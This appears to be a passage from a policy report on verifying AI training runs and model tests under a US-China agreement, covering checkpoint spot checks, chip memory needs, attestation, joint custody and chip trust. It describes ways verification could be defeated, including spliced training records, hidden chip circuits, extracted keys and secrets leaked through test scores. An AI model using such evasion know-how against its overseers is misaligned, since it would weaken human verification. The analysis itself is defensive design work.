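| Segments in the whole run | Share of the run in 29 segments | Time on 757 H100s | Time on 757 H20s | Storage for all checkpoints (petabytes) |
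|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 112 days | 749 days | 12 |
| 10,000 | 0.29% | 11 days | 75 days | 120 |
| 100,000 | 0.029% | 1 day | 7 days | 1,200 |

A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so keeping every checkpoint in the last row would be extremely expensive. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by having the developer publish a hash of each batch of checkpoints during training. A random draw then selects the segments to check, and the developer deletes the checkpoints from the rest. The draw has to come after the hash, or the developer could train only the selected segments honestly.

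Nguyen and colleagues tested this only on models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Their full method also compares the run with a second one that the verifier does from scratch, and the whole check takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing power as one retraining. For a run of 10^26 operations, even one retraining would take 757 H100s more than ten years, so an enclave could use only the spot checks.

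Spot checks are vulnerable to what Baker and colleagues call a "glue-ing" attack, in which a developer joins records from different runs and presents them as one. The only false steps are at the joins, so a random sample of segments would probably miss them. Baker and colleagues suggest running tests that need little computation on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. These tests would add little to the number of chips needed but would require access to all the checkpoints.

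### Which checks fit on Hopper

Rerunning even one short segment of training requires much more memory than testing the finished model. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the updates and the running averages, or 16,000 gigabytes for a trillion parameters. The table gives the minimum number of chips, rounded up to full servers, based on one byte per parameter for a test and 16 for a rerun. It excludes the extra memory needed for intermediate results.

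| Check | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model with 100 billion parameters | 1 H200 | 1 B200 |
| Test a model with 1 trillion parameters | 8 H200s, or 16 H100s or H20s | 8 B200s |
| Rerun training of a model with 500 billion parameters | 64 H200s | 48 B200s |
| Rerun training of a model with 1 trillion parameters | 120 H200s | 88 B200s |

A single H200 can run the smallest test in full confidential mode. Eight H200s can test the trillion-parameter model, but inspectors would have to guard the links between them, which Nvidia left unencrypted to improve performance.

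By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running single models across eight Blackwell B200s with encrypted links between the chips, which Nvidia's August 2025 software did not allow. Eight B200s are therefore the better choice for testing a large secret model. They would use only about 2 percent of the computing power that a host abroad may offer Chinese companies without a license.

The H20s already in China could also test a trillion-parameter model, but the test would need sixteen of them, which occupy two servers, and Hopper's eight-GPU mode covers only one server. Engineers could divide the model's layers between the servers, as described earlier, or compress the weights to 4 bits so that the model fits on one.

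Rerunning large models takes many servers, whichever generation of chip they use, and confidential mode slows the traffic between servers by sending it through the CPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting delay. Alternatively, a guarded cluster with confidential mode switched off could use the network at full speed. For this check, a larger and better-guarded site would help more than newer chips. The carve-out proposed earlier would also need new terms, because it allows only 64 H200s and bans training.

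### What a host could gain by seizing the chips

Even the larger enclave needs far fewer chips than China can already buy under US rules. Its 757 chips are about 0.09 percent of the 850,000 H200s that CNAS estimated the January cap would allow, not counting AMD's chips. Actual sales have been much smaller, but 757 is still less than 1 percent of the 80,000 H200s that Nvidia's latest quarterly sales to China could represent.

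A host that seized all 757 chips and ran them for a year at 40 percent of peak performance would complete about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the example run. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that leading developers typically train on more than 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size could finish the run in about 29 days, and adding the seized chips would save about five hours.

The chips would be more useful for running models than for training them. If they were H200s, they would fill 94 servers, each able to hold a trillion-parameter model. If each server handled ten long tasks at once, the host could run about 940 AI agents, enough to help a team carrying out cyberattacks. But China could use the same number of chips from its existing stock for that work, without breaking an agreement and losing access to American models.

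The seizure would be more serious under an agreement that limited each state's total computing power. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be hard to exempt sites with hundreds or a few thousand chips from monitoring, because developers are getting better at combining small sites for one large training run. Inspectors should therefore count the enclave towards the host's total.

A rerun would put more secrets at risk than a test, because the enclave would also hold training code, data and checkpoints. A foreign host that broke the protections could copy the current model and learn how to train the next one. That favours holding reruns in the developer's own country, even though an enclave in China would then need many more chips than one used only for tests.

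## Whether each state would trust a chip the other made or holds

In early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into mainland China, according to two unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is more than six times the number of H200s that Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue from China would have bought. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, but Beijing was reluctant to rely more on American technology. A US license therefore doesn't guarantee that a chip will reach an enclave in China, and a chip that does get there is useful only if both states believe its reports.

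### Who made the chip and who holds it

An accelerator's maker designs it, installs its keys and signs its firmware, while its holder controls the building where it runs. Either may be able to steal secrets, which breaks confidentiality, or change the test result, which breaks integrity.

The table assumes that the model under test is Chinese, so the secrets are China's model weights and the American test questions. China has a reason to make the model look harmless, while the United States might want to exaggerate its danger to block its release.

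| Maker | Held in the United States | Held in China | Held in a third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | **Confidentiality:** weights, from the US as maker and holder. **Integrity:** score, from the US | **Confidentiality:** weights, from the US as maker; questions, from China as holder. **Integrity:** score, from both | **Confidentiality:** weights, from the US and the host; questions, from the host. **Integrity:** score, from the US and the host |
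| China | **Confidentiality:** weights, from the US as holder; questions, from China as maker. **Integrity:** score, from both | **Confidentiality:** questions, from China as maker and holder. **Integrity:** score, from China | **Confidentiality:** questions, from China and the host; weights, from the host. **Integrity:** score, from China and the host |

Each state can limit what the other does if one makes the chip and the other holds it, but a state has little protection if the other does both. For example, if a hidden circuit in an American-made H200 in Beijing copied the weights, the copy would still be in a facility guarded by China. A Chinese engineer who wanted to fake the score would have to get past the chip's security without the American inspectors noticing.

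When an American model is tested, the United States supplies the weights, China supplies the questions, and the United States has an incentive to make the model look harmless. American companies would want to use American chips at home, so China would have to accept a score from a machine that the United States both made and held. The equivalent of testing a Chinese model on an H200 in Beijing would be testing an American model on a Huawei accelerator in Virginia. If US companies refused to use a Huawei chip, China could reasonably ask why its own companies should use an American one.

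### What the maker controls

Inspectors need information from a chip's maker to interpret its attestation report. Nvidia runs the services that provide this information for its own chips, as its *Architecture Overview* confirms.

A dishonest maker could certify a fake chip, which could then sign any score. Inspectors can prevent this by recording each chip's public key when it enters the enclave and rejecting reports from any other chip. The maker could also sign firmware that leaks secrets and publish matching reference values. That firmware would have a different hash, so inspectors could agree on one version in advance and refuse all others.

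The chip's maker can stop the tests by revoking a certificate. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says users can no longer use a driver or firmware version once its certificate is revoked, and must switch to another. Washington could use revocation to shut down an enclave in a dispute.

Recording keys and fixing the firmware version would not help if the maker had kept copies of the chips' private keys or hidden a circuit in the design. Baker and colleagues list "untrusted suppliers" among the severe security challenges for verification that relies on the chips themselves.

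Either government might force a company to cooperate. In February 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order. The government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the government could compel a company to sign altered software. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. An inspector therefore has to consider what the maker's government could order, even if the company is honest.

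### Whether attestation can run offline

Attestation can run offline, though information about revoked certificates soon goes out of date. Checking the chip's signature needs no connection. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* documents a public Nvidia service from which inspectors can download the reference values beforehand. Nvidia's *Attestation SDK C++* can then read them from local files.

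Some "local" verifiers still depend on Nvidia. The one in Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* runs the comparison on the user's machine but contacts Nvidia for the reference values and revocation status. Intel's local verifier for Nvidia GPUs depends on Nvidia for the same information.

Revocation data expires quickly. In an example in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, a response about a certificate's status is valid for one day. The two states could download the data on the morning of a test, check that their copies match, and carry them into the room. If Nvidia revoked a certificate that afternoon, the inspectors wouldn't know until later. This risk is small for 64 chips that inspectors have already identified and sealed, but larger for thousands of machines checked remotely.

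Nvidia also offers Trust Outpost, which stores reference values and revocation data at the customer's site and suits computers with no outside connection. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to use it, according to the company's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. A joint inspectorate with Chinese members would therefore need Nvidia's consent, and probably the US government's. The two states would be safer if their own agreement included the right to store and use this data.

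### What the holder can do

The state that holds a chip controls its power supply and who can enter the room. Since 2025, researchers have published physical attacks that defeat attestation on current hardware, and chipmakers largely exclude physical attacks from their security promises. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

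A signed report from a chip in a rival's building is weak evidence unless inspectors know that nobody has tampered with the chip. A holder who extracted the chip's private key could use another machine to sign reports that appear to come from the chip. The best opportunity for tampering would come between tests, when inspectors are away, so the chips need protection all year.

Trust also depends on the operating mode. In one arrangement that Nvidia recommends for AI companies on dedicated machines, the customer has to trust its own administrators but not the building's owner. A joint enclave has no administrators whom both states trust, so it would need the confidential virtual machine described earlier, which also isolates the test from the host's privileged software.

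### China's actions against Nvidia chips

China's government publicly raised doubts about Nvidia in July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume. On July 21 the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to gain access or control. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese-controlled chips. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20.

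Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The statement refers to US lawmakers' calls for location tracking and to unnamed American experts who reportedly said that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It does not describe a flaw that Chinese engineers found in an H20. The summons showed that location checks, which Washington wants to catch smugglers, could make China less willing to use the chips, though it was not a penalty or a formal security review.

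Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. In a later post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that any secret control would also help hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia distinguished such controls from optional software that the user manages. Its recent decision to require GPU rental companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence weakens that distinction.

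In August 2025 Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using H20s. A Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025) says the guidance was strongest for government and national security work but not a complete ban. In some of the notices, the authorities asked companies why they needed H20s instead of Chinese chips and whether they had found security problems. Nvidia replied that the H20 was not meant for the military or government infrastructure.

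China applied similar pressure to the H200 in January 2026. In the week BIS eased its export policy, Chinese customs told its agents the chip was not permitted to enter the country, and officials told technology companies to buy it only if necessary. One person quoted in The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted* called this "basically a ban for now". The same article says Beijing had in effect blocked H20 sales since about August 2025.

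The restrictions later loosened slightly. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that the first chips were arriving, although each company had to keep most of its US-approved allowance outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to AsiaOne.

Beijing's motives appear mixed. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher quoted in the August 2025 report, thought Beijing was using regulatory uncertainty to guarantee Huawei enough customers while still letting companies buy the H20s they needed. But helping Huawei does not fully explain why the strictest guidance covered government and security work. The Decoder reported in January 2026, citing Bloomberg, that China would allow H200s for commercial use but bar them from the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure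 and state-owned enterprises.

This pattern is discouraging for a joint enclave because the enclave would be a government facility doing security work. Chinese officials also reportedly wanted companies to buy H200s for training and use Chinese chips for inference, and testing a finished model is inference. Beijing would probably have to make an exception to its policy, as Washington would.

However, Chinese companies already put valuable models on Nvidia chips. They had ordered more than two million H200s by the end of 2025, according to The Standard's sources. A developer that trains its model on H200s in Beijing has already accepted some risk that the chips contain a hidden American circuit. An H200 enclave there would add American inspectors and a formal test result, but the weights would already have been on an American chip.

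### US distrust of Huawei hardware

The United States has distrusted Huawei for longer, though mainly because of its telephone-network equipment. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee complained that Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, had not fully answered questions about their ties to the Chinese state, and recommended keeping their equipment out of sensitive government systems. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei's telecommunications equipment.

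From December 2027, a law passed in 2022 will bar US federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC, which makes processors for Huawei. An agency that wanted to buy new units of Huawei's Ascend accelerators for an enclave after that date would probably need a waiver, which the law allows on national security grounds.

In 2020, US officials alleged that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through access points intended for police wiretaps. Huawei denied it, and the officials did not publish their technical evidence. Huawei has submitted an opinion from Chinese lawyers that Chinese law does not require manufacturers to install backdoors. Critics doubt that Huawei could refuse an order from the Chinese government, regardless of the law.

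The best public evidence comes from Britain, where Huawei opened a centre in 2010 for security-cleared staff to examine its products under government oversight. The centre's oversight board reported in 2019 that staff had found serious flaws in Huawei's software engineering. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. But staff had trouble confirming that the source code they reviewed matched the software in the equipment. Joint inspectors would face the same problem with Huawei's Ascend chips if the company did not provide reproducible builds.

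The British findings therefore neither show that Huawei has planted a backdoor nor rule one out. They also concern network equipment, and outsiders have examined Huawei's Ascend accelerators much less. An American inspector would have good reason to distrust a lone Ascend chip in China, even without evidence that Huawei had ever faked a result.

### Offline rooms, joint custody and teardowns

An offline room with radio shielding works best against the chip's maker. A circuit hidden in the chip could not transmit the weights or receive a shutdown command, but it could still falsify the score.

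The test results could also leak a small secret. A score between 0 and 1,000 contains about 10 bits of information, far too little to reveal the weights, but 26 scores could in principle carry a 256-bit decryption key. Anyone who had kept an encrypted copy of the model could then decrypt it. The developer should therefore bring the encrypted weights on its own drive, use a new key for each test and leave no copy behind. Reporting only pass or fail would reduce the leak further.

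Under joint custody, locks, seals and cameras from both states make it harder for the state holding the chips to attack them secretly, and make any seizure obvious. But joint custody has to begin before the chips arrive. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the US National Security Agency intercepted American-made network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installed surveillance tools. China would have good reason to reject a shipment of 64 H200s that only American officials had handled.

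Random selection can address this concern. Suppose China chose 64 chips at random from the 600,000 in Hong Kong, which Nvidia made for commercial customers. The United States would have to alter about 6,500 of the 600,000, or 1.1 percent, to have an even chance of getting at least one altered chip into the enclave. If China then took apart another 300 at random, it would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one altered chip. Those 300 chips would cost about $8.1 million, at about $27,000 each. American inspectors would need their own sample because the chips have been in Chinese territory.

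These figures assume that an examiner would recognise an alteration. That is easiest if only some chips have it, because the examiner can compare them with the others. If the maker put the same hidden circuit in every chip, the examiner would need the original design. Checking a scanned chip against its design files is an unsolved research problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Nvidia would be very reluctant to give those files to Chinese inspectors, and Washington would probably forbid it. As with Ascend chips, a teardown also cannot reveal whether the maker has kept copies of the private keys.

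### Running the test on chips from both countries

The two states could run the same test on an Nvidia machine and a Huawei machine and compare the scores. If one chip reports the correct score and the other a false one, the scores will differ. But both machines receive the weights and the questions, so either could leak them.

Let *a* be the chance that the American chip is compromised and *c* the chance that the Chinese chip is. If the two risks are independent:

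chance that both are compromised, so a forgery could go unnoticed = *a* × *c*

chance that at least one is compromised, so secrets could leak = *a* + *c* − (*a* × *c*)

If each chip independently has a 10 percent chance of forging a result and a 10 percent chance of leaking data, using two chips instead of one cuts the risk of an unnoticed forgery from 10 to 1 percent but raises the risk of a leak from 10 to 19 percent. The true chances are unknown, and they would not be independent if both chips were in one building, because the holder could attack both. The second chip protects mainly against a dishonest maker.

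The scores will not match exactly, because the two chips round numbers differently. If the model gets about half of 1,000 questions right and chooses its words with some randomness, two honest runs could easily differ by 4 percentage points. A forger could hide a change of that size, which would matter if the model were close to the agreed danger threshold. With 10,000 questions, the normal difference falls to about 1.4 points. A larger difference would show that something was wrong but not which machine was at fault, so the states would need a rule for what to do next, such as rerunning the test on new chips.

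Splitting the data would limit leaks, but most ways of doing so weaken the check on the score.

| Arrangement | Chips needed to forge a result unnoticed | What one compromised chip could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Same test on both | Two | All the weights and questions |
| Half the questions on each | One, for its half | All the weights and half the questions |
| Half the model's layers on each | One | Half the weights, and probably the questions |
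| Secret sharing with built-in checks | Two | Almost nothing |

One compromise is to split most of the questions between the two machines and give the rest to both. With 1,000 questions, the inspectors could give 200 to both machines and divide the other 800 equally. Each machine would receive 600 questions, with no indication of which ones the other had. If one machine falsified 60 answers, about 20 would be to shared questions. Inspectors would notice the mismatches as long as honest machines rarely disagreed. This protects some of the test questions, but each machine still needs the complete model.

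Secret sharing also protects the weights. It splits every number into two random-looking parts that reveal nothing on their own, and the machines compute on the parts without combining them. This is slow because the machines have to exchange data throughout the calculation. PUMA, a 2023 system that used three computers, needed about five minutes to produce one token from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. At that rate, the 20-million-token exam described earlier would take about 190 years. Later systems are much faster, but even at one token a second the exam would take 231 days, and leading models are far larger, which would slow it further.

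For now, repeating the whole test on both chips makes the most sense when a false score would do more harm than a leak. This could be the case for a model that its developer plans to publish soon, provided the inspectors can replace their questions afterwards. If the model will stay secret, the developer would have to decide whether to accept the second chip at all.

### Equipment that both states build

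Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for building the equipment together. An inspector may want to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but detailed radiation measurements could reveal the weapon's design. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments with an "information barrier", which keeps the measurements inside and shows only a red or green light. Britain and Norway later designed and built a barrier together, with simple electronics that each side could check. Researchers at Princeton University built another around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, because nobody then would have had a reason to sabotage it for a future warhead inspection. The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, while the H100 has 80 billion, so two states could not check an accelerator as thoroughly. They might be able to check that thoroughly a small separate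 device that holds the enclave's keys, limits its output and signs the result. However, that device could not verify that the accelerator had calculated the score correctly.
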